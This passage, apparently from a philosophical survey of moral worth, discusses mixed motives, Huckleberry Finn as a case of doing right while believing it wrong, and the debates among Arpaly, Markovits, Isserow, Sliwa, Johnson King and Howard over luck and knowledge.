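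She would not have taken calculus without the requirement, so this is a case of mixed motives, not overdetermination. But the requirement alone doesn't explain her choice, since another course would have satisfied it. Arpaly thinks it would be unjust of the professor to treat her like a classmate who has to be dragged there "kicking and screaming", and says that moral motives can be mixed in the same way. Arpaly's moral example is Hans Miklas, a character in Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, who joins the Nazis partly out of hatred and frustration and partly out of a real desire for social justice. When the party comes to power and injustice gets worse, he publicly denounces the party, knowing that this will destroy him.

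The student is a problem for the view that a motive earns either full credit or none. She fails Fearnley's test if colleges without the requirement are normal, yet her interest in mathematics is genuine and helps explain what she did. Tal and Tierney likewise argue, against both main camps, that more than one kind of motivation can affect an action's moral worth. It seems natural to say that the student deserves some credit, though less than one who would have signed up anyway.

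### Returning a lost wallet

Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a bus, with cash and an address in it, and takes it to the owner's door. Returning it is right because it is his and he will suffer from losing it. She might act from duty, from concern for the owner, or in the hope of a reward. In the table, "duty alone" means that she thinks only that returning it is right. In the last two columns, she does not think about duty.

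| | Duty alone | Duty and concern, each enough | Concern and reward, each enough | Concern and reward, enough only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle citation | Worth: duty won unaided | No worth: concern helped | No worth: duty was absent | No worth: duty was absent |
| Fitness report | Worth: duty was enough | Worth: duty was present and enough | No worth: duty was absent | No worth: duty was absent |
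| Herman | Worth: she acted on duty | Worth only if duty was her sole ground | No worth: she did not act on duty | No worth: she did not act on duty |
| Simmons | Action and person both have worth: she acted from a moral maxim | Person has worth if she puts duty first; action only if duty produced it | Neither has worth: she has adopted no moral maxim | Neither has worth: she has adopted no moral maxim |
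| Right-reasons thesis | No worth: what makes it right did not move her | Worth: the owner's loss moved her | Worth: the owner's loss moved her | Unclear: the loss moved her, but not enough by itself |
| Fearnley | No worth: what makes it right did not move her | Worth if her concern would normally be enough | Worth if her concern would normally be enough without a reward | Probably no worth: with no reward she would keep it |

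Each row has at least one uncomfortable verdict. The Kantian theories treat a woman who would gladly have returned the wallet without a reward the same as one who needed the prospect of a reward, because neither was thinking of duty. The right-reasons thesis, taken strictly, denies credit to a woman who crosses town to return a stranger's money simply because she thinks it right. In the last column, Arpaly's student suggests a little credit, while Markovits's phrase "fully motivated" suggests none.

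The theories also differ in how far anyone could apply them. If the woman finds another wallet, whose owner plainly can't afford a reward, and returns that one too, we learn that she did not need the reward. This is the kind of thing Fearnley wants to know. Herman asks, in the second column, whether duty was the woman's only ground or she also acted on her concern. Watching her return more wallets would not answer this, because either motive would be enough to make her return them.

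## Huckleberry Finn, who does right while believing it wrong

A woman who returns a wallet out of concern for its owner may not be thinking about duty, but if asked, she would presumably agree that returning it was right. In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck protects a friend who is escaping from slavery, but he would not agree that he had done right, and he feels guilty afterwards. If his action has moral worth, people can earn credit for doing the right thing even when they believe it is wrong.

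Huck is a boy running away from an abusive home. He is travelling on a raft with Jim, an escaped slave he has promised not to betray, when he begins to feel that he ought to turn him in. Everyone he knows believes that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never done Huck any harm. Huck also thinks people should be loyal to their friends, but he assumes that property rights matter more. He looks for an excuse not to report Jim but can't find one, because it never occurs to him to question slavery. He decides to report Jim and at once feels "light as a feather".

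Huck sets off in a canoe while Jim calls affectionately after him, and soon meets two slave hunters. He tries to tell them about Jim but can't get the words out. He says the man on the raft is white, then keeps them away by pretending the man is his father and has smallpox. He goes back to Jim feeling "bad and low", sure that he was too weak to do right. Then he realizes he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to do whatever comes handiest from now on.

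### Soft-heartedness or recognition

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, used the episode to examine how sympathy relates to bad morality, by which he meant a morality whose principles he deeply disapproved of. He counted every sort of fellow-feeling as sympathy, including pity and a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone. Such a feeling may lead a person to help, but Bennett insisted that it is not a judgement about what the person ought to do. On this reading, Huck has only a feeling to set against his moral principles, and the feeling wins. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply, notes that Bennett thought irrationality defeats reason when sympathy defeats morality, even if the result is good.

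Arpaly thinks Bennett's reading makes Huck a racist boy who accidentally does something good. She compares mere soft-heartedness to the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes. If a mechanism like that had stopped Huck from betraying Jim, he would not have acted for a reason and would deserve no credit.

According to *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012), Bennett himself suggested that Huck's failure to turn Jim in was praiseworthy as well as right. James Montmarquet denied this because Huck did not believe he should help. Bennett's description of the motive doesn't settle who is right. A reflex earns no credit, but if Huck's sympathy is a response to the danger Jim is in, he resembles Kant's sympathetic philanthropist, and the arguments about the philanthropist apply to him too.

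Sympathy and moral judgement may also be less separate than Bennett supposed. One of his real examples was Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Bennett thought Himmler kept his human sympathies but overruled them, and suffered stomach pains as a result. Holton points out in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that, in the speech Bennett quotes, Himmler said Germans owed decency only to people of their own blood. Himmler was also discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before he murdered anyone. There is no evidence that he had any sympathy for his victims to overrule.

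In Arpaly's version of the story, Huck has come to see Jim as a person. His opinions are racist but he reacts to Jim as an equal, the reverse of someone who holds liberal opinions but crosses the road when they see a person of another race. He and Jim speak the same way, have the same superstitions and are ignorant of the same things. Day after day on the raft, Huck gets the impression that Jim is much like himself, though he never stops to think about it. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he really saw him as less than human. When the slave hunters appear, he can't give Jim up, largely because he sees him as a person.

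On this reading, Huck acts for a morally important reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly stresses that he does not even secretly believe he is doing right. She calls this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, usually by doing something worse, such as having another drink. In the inverse case, the person does something better. Arpaly thinks such people are common. A student may wave a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preach selfishness, then lose sleep helping his classmates. We usually think he is a good person who is bad at abstract thinking, rather than a bad person who got lucky. Arpaly likewise concludes that Huck is a good boy with imperfect knowledge.

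### What Huck believed

Holton doubts that Huck was as ignorant as this. He calls the condition Arpaly describes moral blindsight, after patients who can avoid obstacles they are apparently unaware of seeing. On a reading tour in 1895, Twain added some lines to this episode. In them, when Jim calls after him, Huck says that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". He keeps paddling because he has made up his mind to, and has given up trying to work out what he ought to do. If so, he has no settled judgement to act against when he lies to the slave hunters.

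Twain introduced the reading as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton takes him to mean that a conscience monitors a person and makes him feel guilty for breaking whatever moral code he has picked up, good or bad. Huck feels guilty for saving Jim because of what he learned at home, and would have felt guilty for betraying him because of what he learned on the raft. Guilt over betraying Jim would make little sense unless Huck already had some idea that his loyalty to Jim was a moral matter.

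Johnson King has a more general argument against moral blindsight. She holds that people do something accidentally if they have no idea that they are doing it. So if Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, he does it accidentally and deserves no credit for it. Holton agrees with much of what she says about Huck but thinks her principle is too strong. To turn a bicycle without skidding, a rider briefly steers the opposite way so that the bicycle leans into the turn. Most cyclists do this reliably, and not by accident, without knowing that they do it. But Huck is not much like a cyclist, because he notices what he is doing and worries about it. Holton thinks a boy who trusted Jim and knew that Jim trusted him would have grounds for thinking that protecting Jim was in some way good.

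Arpaly replies that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain had in mind. Holton objects that our good opinion of Huck comes from reading many pages about him and Jim, and we can't assume we would still hold it if we changed his psychology. That is a reasonable worry about relying on the novel, but it doesn't show that nobody ever does right while believing it wrong.

Arpaly gives a more ordinary example in her later paper. Ted says that he may not be a moral guy, because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. He does care that people aren't miserable and that his friends are happy. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink so that she can relax and talk, although he believes that drinking is immoral. Ted knows that he is being kind, but he doesn't think that this makes it right to buy the drink.

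Ted's case suggests that Holton's objection applies to only part of Arpaly's view. A person can see some good in what he is doing and still believe that it is wrong overall, as Huck may have done before Jim's voice unsettled him. Arpaly now uses "Huck Finn case" for any case in which someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right but believes it is wrong, and such a person may still see some good in it.

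Some philosophers object that a man who thinks drinking and gambling are typical immoral acts must mean something different by "morality". Arpaly answers that we would then have to say the same of Kant, who thought it wrong to sell one's hair. A slave owner and an abolitionist could also argue about whether slavery was wrong while meaning the same thing by "wrong".

### The right-reasons thesis and the depth of Huck's concern

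Arpaly's theory of moral worth has two clauses. The right-reasons clause is the right-reasons thesis. The concern clause holds that, other things being equal, an agent is more praiseworthy the stronger the moral concern that led to her action. Moral concern here means concern *de re*.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends what she calls the Coincident Reasons Thesis, which holds that an action is morally worthy if and only if the agent's "motivating reasons for acting coincide with the reasons morally justifying the action" (quoted in Toppinen 2018, *From duty for the right reasons*). The justifying reasons are the reasons why the moral law requires the action, and they do not include the fact that the law requires it. On this view, Huck's protection of Jim has moral worth if it is right because Jim is a person who would lose his freedom, and if Huck acts for that reason.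 Isserow notes in *Moral Worth: Having It Both Ways* that Markovits even allows that a person with no beliefs about what she ought to do could act with moral worth.

Toppinen separates two claims that Arpaly and Markovits both accept: that acting for the right-making reasons is sufficient for moral worth, and that it is necessary. Huck's case bears mainly on sufficiency. If he deserves credit, a person can deserve it without the motive of duty or a correct moral belief. His case doesn't show that people who act from duty deserve no credit. Arpaly supports that claim partly with examples of people whose wish to do right rests on a warped idea of what is right.

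Markovits thinks the appeal of her account doesn't depend on any particular theory of what makes actions right. But she argues that the account has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and she treats this as an objection to utilitarianism. Huck's case illustrates the difficulty. If protecting Jim is right because it produces the most happiness, and Huck cares only about Jim, he may not be acting for the reason that makes it right. Sharadin and Chappell offered utilitarians different solutions to a similar problem about the shopkeeper.

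Arpaly's concern clause explains why she gives Huck much more credit than Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister. Goebbels's diaries show that he surprisingly often felt compassion for victims of the Nazi regime, which he called weakness of will. He blamed it on fatigue and stress and usually overcame it easily. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. We can suppose that he acts for the same reasons as Huck and also thinks he is doing wrong. His friends might excuse the lapse because he was exhausted, and Arpaly thinks that for the same reason we need not praise him.

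Huck doesn't need to be tired or drunk to help Jim. His concern for Jim overcomes his principles even when he is trying hard to act on them, and Arpaly takes this as a sign that his racism is shallower than his concern. That concern can be deep even though he never endorses it, just as a woman may love a man deeply while believing that she shouldn't, or without realising that she does. Arpaly also doesn't think that Huck's failure to carry out his plan shows poor self-control. She compares him to Aristotle's brave man, who fears disgrace more than death and so doesn't have to force himself to fight.

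The comparison with Goebbels is convincing, but it depends on how much we know about him and Huck. Arpaly suggests three rough signs of deep concern: what people feel, what they notice and how much it takes to stop them. A bird lover, for example, is more likely to notice a bird on the roof. Huck shows all three signs while he is on the raft. Near the end of the novel, however, he goes along with Tom Sawyer in a cruel and pointless game at Jim's expense, and some philosophers have concluded that he is a deeply flawed person. Holton is unsure what to make of these chapters and mostly follows Hemingway's advice to stop reading before them. Arpaly could say that Huck's concern was deep when he lied to the slave hunters and that Tom's influence later weakened it, or that it was never as deep as it looked. Only the second explanation would reduce the credit he deserves for the lie.

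Joshua Gert objects to the Coincident Reasons Thesis because he takes it to require that an agent's reasons match the moral reasons in strength as well as in content. He argues that they can't, any more than a line can coincide with a square. A motivating reason has only one kind of strength, which is how strongly it moves the agent. A moral reason has both justifying strength, which determines what it can make permissible, and requiring strength, which determines what it can make obligatory. The chance to save a stranger from a burning house might justify a woman in risking her life without requiring her to do more than call the fire brigade.

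Markovits could amend the thesis so that motives need to match only the requiring strength of moral reasons. Then the woman's concern for the stranger would have to be strong enough to make her call the fire brigade, but not so strong that she ran into the house. If she did run in, her action would have less moral worth than the phone call, which is absurd. Markovits could avoid this only by denying that people can ever do more than duty requires, which Gert also finds implausible.

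Arpaly's theory doesn't have this problem, because her concern clause gives more credit for more concern and doesn't require a match. Markovits could also drop the requirement about strength and require only that the reasons have the same content. But then Huck and the exhausted Goebbels would seem to deserve equal credit, since Arpaly stipulates that they act for the same reasons. Markovits might accept this and say that they differ in character, though most people will feel that Huck also deserves more credit for what he did.

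### Schmuck Finn and the case for pluralism

Paulina Sliwa thinks moral worth requires knowing that one's action is right and being moved by a concern to do right. So she denies that Huck's action has moral worth, though she finds much to admire in him and can praise his kindness and his loyalty to Jim. She can also compare him to Dora, the concertgoer who kept a forgotten promise by accident. But Dora's kind motive had nothing to do with the promise, whereas Huck's loyalty is a response to the person he ought to protect. It seems odd to admire Huck for caring about Jim but give him no credit for saving him.

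Isserow thinks Huck's case is less of a problem for Kantians than people suppose, because he may be too young to act either from duty or against it. But she wants a theory of moral worth to recognise what children and morally confused people achieve. She therefore defends the pluralist thesis that, as far as motives are concerned, an action has moral worth if and only if the agent is moved either by the fact that it is right or by the considerations that make it right. She adds that neither motive is in itself worthier than the other.

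To show that duty can be enough by itself, Isserow invents a counterpart to Huck called Schmuck Finn. Schmuck had the same upbringing as Huck, but he has read some moral philosophy, which convinced him that slavery is wrong. He can't rid himself of his hatred, and he feels nothing for Jim that would move him to let Jim go. He helps Jim only because he wants to do what is right. Isserow agrees that he may well be a schmuck, but she thinks he deserves praise for what he did because he questioned the feelings he grew up with and refused to act on them.

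Isserow thinks that critics of duty often have a childish picture of conscience as something like Jiminy Cricket in *Pinocchio*, who has a store of moral rules and speaks up when the boy is tempted. A person who merely applied such rules might deserve little credit, but a conscientious adult takes other people's claims seriously and is willing to revise her own views. For example, she might be about to invite a friend to speak at a conference, then ask herself whether it would be fairer to invite a stranger whose work fits the topic better.

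Isserow denies that someone with both motives would deserve the most credit. If a friend lends you the airfare for an important job interview as soon as she hears about it, part of what you admire is that she didn't first consider whether she ought to. If Schmuck had been fond of Jim, he would have had less to overcome. Isserow therefore thinks that Huck and Schmuck are praiseworthy in different ways. The argument is convincing about the friend but less so about Schmuck, since it is hard to believe that a little affection for Jim would have made his action worse in any respect.

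### Arpaly's argument that pluralists can't have it both ways

Arpaly argues that Huck and Schmuck can't both deserve esteem. Her argument, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

1. A motive that confers moral worth is never the motive of a blameworthy action.
2. People who are honestly mistaken about morality sometimes do wrong out of concern for morality *de dicto*.
3. So if concern *de dicto* confers moral worth, an honest belief that one's action is right excuses one from blame.
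4. If believing an action right excuses a person from blame, believing it wrong deprives her of esteem.
5. So if concern *de dicto* confers moral worth, Huck deserves no esteem.
6. But if concern *de re* confers moral worth, Huck does deserve esteem.
7. So the two kinds of concern can't both confer moral worth.

Arpaly bases the opening premise on Kant's idea that a good will shines like a jewel even when it achieves nothing. If someone honestly tries to do good and fails only because she knows too little economics, it seems unfair to blame her. The premise excludes people with mixed motives and what Arpaly calls "shenanigans", such as deceiving oneself into a convenient belief.

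Arpaly supports the link between blame and esteem by comparing moral mistakes with factual ones. Suppose Eve gives Sasha poison, believing that it is a vitamin pill. We don't blame her. Now suppose she gives him a vitamin pill, believing that it is poison. She deserves no esteem for improving his health, even if she isn't trying to kill him and only enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. If moral ignorance excuses people who do wrong in the same way as factual ignorance, Arpaly argues, it must also deprive people of esteem when they do right while believing it wrong, as Huck does.

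Arpaly also applies the argument to people who do wrong while believing it right. If Huck deserves esteem although he thinks he is doing wrong, then thinking that one is doing right should not excuse wrongdoing. A sincere Nazi who kills people because he believes it is his duty would therefore be to blame. But if concern *de dicto* confers moral worth, he has an excuse, so a pluralist seems to have to say both that he is to blame and that he has an excuse.

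A pluralist could try to avoid this by denying that anyone makes honest mistakes about such things. Isserow thinks it is harder than we assume to imagine a slaveholder who was justified in believing slavery permissible, since on some views of evidence slaveholders had excellent evidence that it was wrong. Arpaly concedes that many Nazis probably came to their beliefs through anger, fear or pride, but she doubts that this explains every case. Kant thought masturbation was a grave wrong, most likely because his parents and teachers all thought so and he never heard anybody question it. People also make honest mistakes in mathematics, and we don't attribute a student's failure in calculus to a secret wish to fail.

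### Whether praise and blame are symmetrical

A pluralist has most reason to reject the premise that if believing an action right excuses a person from blame, believing it wrong deprives her of esteem. Eve's belief that the vitamin pill is poison rules out both of the motives that pluralists value. She can't be giving Sasha the pill for his own good, since she thinks it will kill him, and if she knows that poisoning people is wrong, she can't be giving it to him because it is right. Huck's belief that protecting Jim is wrong rules out only the second motive. He can still protect Jim because Jim is a person who would lose his freedom, and according to the pluralist, that is enough for Huck to deserve esteem.

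A better test of the premise would be a case in which Eve makes a factual mistake but has a good motive. Suppose she gives Sasha a pill because it will stop his pain, but falsely believes that it will also ruin his kidneys and that giving it to him is wrong. In fact the pill is harmless and giving it to him is right. Eve has acted on the feature that makes her action right, yet she seems to deserve little esteem. This seems to support Arpaly, because Eve's belief that she is doing wrong seems to cancel the credit for her good motive.

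But there is another explanation. Eve was prepared to ruin Sasha's kidneys, which shows that she cares too little about something important. Huck was prepared to ignore Miss Watson's claim to own Jim, but that claim has no moral weight, so his action shows no such fault. Eve's case therefore gives us no reason to deny Huck esteem, and the pluralist can reject the symmetry.

The sincere Nazi is still a problem for the pluralist. The pluralist could hold that one good motive is always enough to earn the agent esteem when the action is right and to excuse him when it is wrong. This is consistent, but it excuses the Nazi because he meant to do his duty, although he cared nothing for the people he killed. Isserow acknowledges that it may be hard to accept that moral ignorance could excuse slaveholders. She thinks it would be harder still to say that they deserve praise, but a pluralist can avoid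 that by restricting moral worth to right actions.

Pluralists who want to blame the Nazi can instead reject Arpaly's opening premise and say that a motive can make right actions creditworthy without excusing every wrong one. Huck's case makes this plausible, because if Jim had been a murderer likely to kill again, Huck might have lied for him out of the same loyalty, and we might have blamed him. Isserow similarly describes a father who lets his frightened daughter miss an inoculation because he can't bear to upset her. Cases like his don't show that love can never give an action moral worth.

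Arpaly can answer this, because she allows that benevolence can earn partial credit even though it sometimes leads to blameworthy actions. She imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him that someone liked his work. This is true, but she would have said it even if it were false, and lying to him would have been wrong. She deserves some credit for her kindness, though less than if she had also respected his right not to be deceived. Full credit requires the whole set of moral concerns in the right proportions, and Arpaly thinks that someone who does wrong because of this mixture is not to blame.

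Arpaly thinks concern *de dicto* can't be part of the mixture, because what it adds depends on what the person believes. Someone might be moved mostly by benevolence and fairness, and partly by what she calls morality, by which she means racial purity. If she does wrong as a result and is to blame for it, the mixture doesn't earn full credit. If she is not to blame, it must be because her moral beliefs excuse her, and then Huck's beliefs would deprive him of esteem.

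This is a good reply, but it relies on the premise in dispute, that whatever earns full credit for right actions must fully excuse wrong ones. Her answer also raises the question of whether Huck, who we know cares about Jim, has all the other moral concerns in the right proportions. If he doesn't, he may deserve only partial credit, though still far more than Goebbels. A pluralist could say that Schmuck deserves partial credit as well.

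In reply to Isserow's suggestion that Huck and Schmuck deserve different kinds of praise, Arpaly argues that the two kinds of concern can require a person to do different things. If the clever teacher recommends something terrible, Diana de Dicto obeys and Deirdre de Rey refuses, and it makes sense to ask which of them acts as a good person would. Someone with both concerns might not have to choose between them at first. She could treat her horror at the idea as evidence that the teacher had made a mistake, and keep refusing while she looked for it. But if she found no mistake and remained convinced, as Huck was when he set off in the canoe, she would have to decide which concern to act on.

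## Right actions that seem lucky: the lift to work and the extremist

Concern *de dicto* and concern *de re* can lead people to do different things, as they did with Diana and Deirdre. But even when one of these concerns leads someone to do the right thing, luck may have played a part, and critics of each concern use an example to show this.

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Paulina Sliwa describes Jean, whose friend has missed the bus to work and is worried about being late for an important meeting. Jean gives her a lift because she wants to spare her the serious embarrassment of arriving late. We are to assume that this is the right thing to do, and that it is right because it prevents the embarrassment. Sliwa grants that Jean did not spare her friend by accident, since that was what she wanted to do, but thinks it was a fluke that she did the right thing. Sliwa asks what would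 have happened if Jean could have spared her friend only by killing the friend's ex-boyfriend, since a desire to prevent embarrassment does not rule that out.

Arpaly's example is Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing people is not wrong in general but that killing a fellow Jew is a grave sin. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but he doesn't because he wants to do the right thing.

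Jean acts for the reason that makes the lift right, so her case is a problem for the right-reasons thesis. The view that wanting to do right is enough has trouble with Ron, who wants to do right. The two cases don't seem equally troubling, because most people would give Jean credit for the lift, while hardly anyone would admire Ron for leaving Tamara alive. So a theory should either deny credit to Ron without denying it to Jean, or explain why we are wrong about her.

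Singh gives a milder example than Ron, who is so alarming that he may distract us from the structure of his case. Simon helps a friend move house at short notice because he wants to do the right thing, and helping is right. But Simon thinks that doing right means benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies. Singh argues that the connection between Simon's wish to do right and the rightness of his action is too tenuous to earn him credit.

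### Knowing that the action is right

Sliwa's solution is that a right action has moral worth if and only if both a concern to do right and knowledge that the action is right motivate it. This is the view that led her to deny Huck credit. The knowledge is supposed to eliminate the luck, because someone who knows something could not easily have been mistaken about it. So if Jean gives the lift because she knows it is right, she could not easily have been doing something wrong. She could never know that killing the ex-boyfriend was right, because it would be wrong.

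Sliwa also considers people like Ron. She mentions a bureaucrat like Adolf Eichmann, who seems to care about doing right but thinks this means carrying out his superior's orders without question. If he receives a harmless order, he may do the right thing by following it, but he doesn't know that it is right.

It is less clear that the requirement excludes Ron. He correctly believes that killing Tamara would be wrong, and he infers this from two other true beliefs, that killing Jews is wrong and that Tamara is Jewish. If she has always been Jewish, and his sect is not about to change its teaching, he could not easily have been mistaken about whether killing her would be wrong. Sliwa can reply that knowledge also requires good grounds, and that a man who sees nothing wrong with killing everybody else can't have good grounds for thinking it wrong to kill Jews. That is plausible, but it means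 Ron fails the requirement because he doesn't understand why killing Tamara would be wrong. A defender of the right-reasons thesis would say something very close to this.

Singh points out that the other side of the debate could also adopt a knowledge requirement, which Sliwa treats as an advantage of her side. Its defenders could say that an action has moral worth when the agent acts on the features that make it right and knows that they make it right.

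Zoë Johnson King rejects the requirement because people often act well without knowing whether they will succeed. Suppose a treatment probably won't work but is the patient's only chance, so a doctor tries it, and it saves him. She didn't know that she was saving his life, yet she seems to deserve credit for it. As Singh notes, one could answer that the right thing to do in such cases is to try one's best, which the doctor knew she was doing.

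### Doing the right thing deliberately

Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, argues that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent was trying to act rightly and succeeded. Someone who is trying to act rightly wants, for its own sake, to do whatever morality requires of her, tries to work out what that is, and does what she takes to be required because it is right. Johnson King also describes a person who succeeds in this as doing the right thing *deliberately*, the opposite of doing it by accident.

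On this view, if Jean thought only about her friend's embarrassment, her action has no moral worth, because she deliberately spared her friend but did not deliberately do the right thing. Ron is a problem for the view because he seems to pass its test. He wants to do right, has a belief about what is right, acts on it against a strong temptation, and succeeds. Johnson King could say that he skipped the inquiry, but we can imagine that he spent years studying the question with the wrong teachers. Or she could say that he succeeded by luck, and so not deliberately. Singh objects that she offers no account of what makes an action deliberate. Her view therefore excludes accidents by definition but gives no way to identify which right actions are accidents.

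Johnson King recommends assessing separately the motives, beliefs and actions of well-meaning people who have false moral beliefs. We could then count Ron's wish to do right in his favour, as far as it goes, and still call his beliefs appalling. This may be partly right, since he would have killed Tamara without that wish. But it doesn't settle whether he deserves credit for sparing her, and few people would accept that he does.

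Her better reply is that her opponents have the same problem. The features that make actions right depend on other features. If an action is right because it is fair, something else makes it fair, perhaps that it shares out burdens on reasonable grounds. People can therefore care about fairness and be badly wrong about what it is, just as they can with rightness. Suppose Ron's cousin cares about fairness for its own sake but thinks that only Jews are owed it. He refuses to cheat Tamara because it would be unfair. If unfairness is what makes cheating wrong, he acts for the right-making reason, yet he seems no more admirable than Ron. So the extremist is a problem for both sides, though a defender of the right-reasons thesis could try to describe the relevant reasons more precisely.

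Johnson King's principle is that people do something accidentally if they have no idea they are doing it. Holton tested it on cyclists, and others have offered more counterexamples. Howard (2020), in *One Desire Too Many*, imagines a footballer called Renaldo who makes magnificent plays but is so humble, and has such high standards, that he believes none of them is great. He says he just tries to put the ball in the net. His plays are still great because of his talent and training, not by accident. Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth & Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, describes a portrait painter, Johan, who thinks only pictures of nature can be beautiful. He paints beautiful portraits with great skill but would deny that they are beautiful.

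These examples count strongly against the principle as a general claim about accidents, but they are less decisive about moral worth. We know that Renaldo's goals are no accident because he has scored so many, whereas moral worth belongs to single actions, including those of people who have seldom acted well before.

### Isserow's dilemma

There may be a simpler way to defend Jean. We could say that her lift was not a matter of luck because she would presumably never kill anyone to save a friend from embarrassment. On this proposal, a person deserves credit only if she is disposed to respond well to moral considerations in general.

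Sliwa objects that what Jean would have done about the ex-boyfriend is irrelevant to whether she deserves credit for the lift, and Isserow agrees. The standard illustration is Markovits's dog-lover, who seems to deserve praise for rescuing the strangers even though she would have saved her dog instead if it had also needed rescuing.

Jean's case therefore raises Isserow's dilemma. Facts about what an agent would have done in other circumstances seem necessary to rule out luck but irrelevant to credit. Sliwa thinks her own theory avoids the dilemma because it bases credit only on what the person actually wanted and knew. Isserow replies that the theory doesn't mention other circumstances explicitly but still depends on them, because whether someone knows something depends partly on how easily she could have been wrong.

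Sliwa's requirement that the agent know the act is right makes moral worth too hard to achieve. Isserow imagines a man called John who sees a child drowning in the sea. He is morally required to save her, but he isn't sure of this, because he wonders whether the risk would violate his duties to himself. He is justifiably slightly more confident than not that he ought to save her, so he jumps in and brings her back. That is too little confidence for knowledge, so Sliwa must deny that the rescue has moral worth, even though John cared enough about doing right to risk his life for it.

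Sliwa softens such verdicts by crediting people for other things they did right. Her example is Peter, who researches carefully and then gives to a charity that, unknown to him, makes famines worse. He deserves no credit for that donation, but he can deserve it for giving up part of his income and following expert advice, both of which he knew to be right. This approach doesn't work well for John. We could divide his rescue into stages and praise him for spotting the child and swimming towards her, but it would be bizarre to withhold praise for saving her.

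### Acting competently

Isserow's solution is to drop the requirement that a creditable action would also have turned out right in other circumstances. On her account, an action is non-accidentally right if the agent acts from a concern for its rightness, or for the features that make it right, and brings it about competently. She takes this idea of competence from the philosopher Gwen Bradford's work on achievement. It requires justified beliefs about what one is doing, but no special expertise. John may be a terrible swimmer and still be competent in this sense, because he is justified in believing that he ought to save the child.

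The competence condition is meant to exclude people like Cara, who very much wants to do her duty but has no idea whether it includes giving to famine relief. She tosses a coin to decide, and gives when it comes up tails. Her motive is fine, but she has no insight into what makes the donation right, so her giving isn't much of an achievement.

On this account, Jean can deserve credit on the same terms as the woman who helped the artist, provided Jean is justified in believing that she ought to help. This fits how we treat people in ordinary life, since most of us would thank a friend who rushed over simply because she wanted to help.

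Two cases are harder for the account. One is a variation on Singh's example of Dora, who relied on misleading evidence when she went to a concert to support a charity, and found that she had kept a promise she had forgotten making. In Singh's version, Isserow can exclude her because supporting the charity is not what made going right. But suppose Dora had gone because she thought it was right. She would then have had a moral concern and a justified and correct belief that she was acting rightly. She would seem to meet every condition, yet it would still be an accident that she did what she ought to have done.

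Singh compares the original Dora to someone whose belief is justified but true only by luck, like a person who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Philosophers generally deny that such a person knows the time, which is a point in favour of Sliwa's requirement. Isserow might do better to restore a condition she drops from Bradford's account, which requires the relevant beliefs to be true as well as justified. Dora would then fail, because her belief about where the money was going was false. John would still pass, as he had no false beliefs about the child.

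The other hard case is Ron, whom Isserow does not discuss. He acts from a concern for rightness, so whether his action has moral worth depends on whether he is justified in believing that he ought to spare Tamara. For Isserow, justification depends on how things look from the person's own point of view. If Ron grew up among extremists and never heard a good argument against them, he may well be justified in that sense. She could answer that nobody is justified in thinking that killing is fine, but that is not the belief he acts on. Her explanation of Cara's case gives her a better reply, which is that Ron, like Cara, has no insight into what makes his action right. But if that excludes him, competence requires some grasp of the right-making reasons as well as justified belief, even when the motive is duty.

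### Whether Jean was lucky at all

Howard defends Jean more directly. He calls the kind of luck that worries Sliwa "sufficiency luck", which arises when a reason is strong enough to make an act right but could easily have been too weak. The embarrassment counts in favour of the lift, but it would not have been enough to make the lift right if Jean's neighbour had been dying and needed her help.

Howard points out that most good reasons are like this. Seeming to see my hands is enough to justify my belief that I have hands, but it wouldn't be if I suspected that a demon was deceiving me. We don't usually conclude from this that people know they have hands only by luck.

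He thinks Sliwa is wrong to hold Jean's motive fixed while changing her situation, because what matters is whether her motives change when her reasons do. A footballer who scores by a centimetre would have missed if the ball had landed slightly further to the left and he had moved his leg in exactly the same way. But a good player would have moved his leg differently. Similarly, a good person who learned that her neighbour was dying would no longer be moved to drive her friend to work.

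This is convincing if Jean pays attention to such things. Howard admits that if she were insensitive to evidence about what is right, her acting rightly would be a fluke. His reply therefore relies on what Jean would do in other circumstances, so it runs into the other half of Isserow's dilemma. The dog-lover's motives would not change as they should if her dog were in danger too, yet she seems to deserve credit for saving the strangers. Her case supports Howard's remark that much more needs to be said about which other circumstances count.

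He also argues that "right" can mean either objectively right, which doesn't depend on what we know, or subjectively right, which does. If all the evidence suggests that one bottle contains the antidote, but it is really in the other, giving the patient the first bottle is subjectively right and objectively wrong. Howard assumes that if it is subjectively right for Jean to help her friend, she has enough reason to believe that helping is right. If she has enough reason and is sensitive to her evidence, it is no fluke that she did what was subjectively right. If she lacks enough reason, helping wasn't subjectively right, so she didn't luckily do the right thing. Sliwa's argument therefore works only if moral worth requires doing what is objectively right, which many philosophers deny.

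Dora's case poses a problem for this argument. On her evidence, going to the concert was a good way to help a charity, so it may have been subjectively right, and she went for that reason. If moral worth concerned only subjective rightness, she would deserve credit for acting rightly, but her case is supposed to be a clear example of someone who doesn't deserve it.

### Knowing how to respond

Cunningham agrees with Sliwa that acting on a right-making reason isn't enough, but he thinks the agent also needs know-how, rather than knowledge that the action is right. In his example, Lucy has promised her partner that she will take the children to school, but she also has an unimportant work meeting that would be mildly awkward to miss. She keeps her promise because she made it, so she does the right thing for the right reason. But if she had thought it through, she would have reasoned that work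 meetings generally take priority over promises to family, except when keeping the promise would also make her happy, as it would today.

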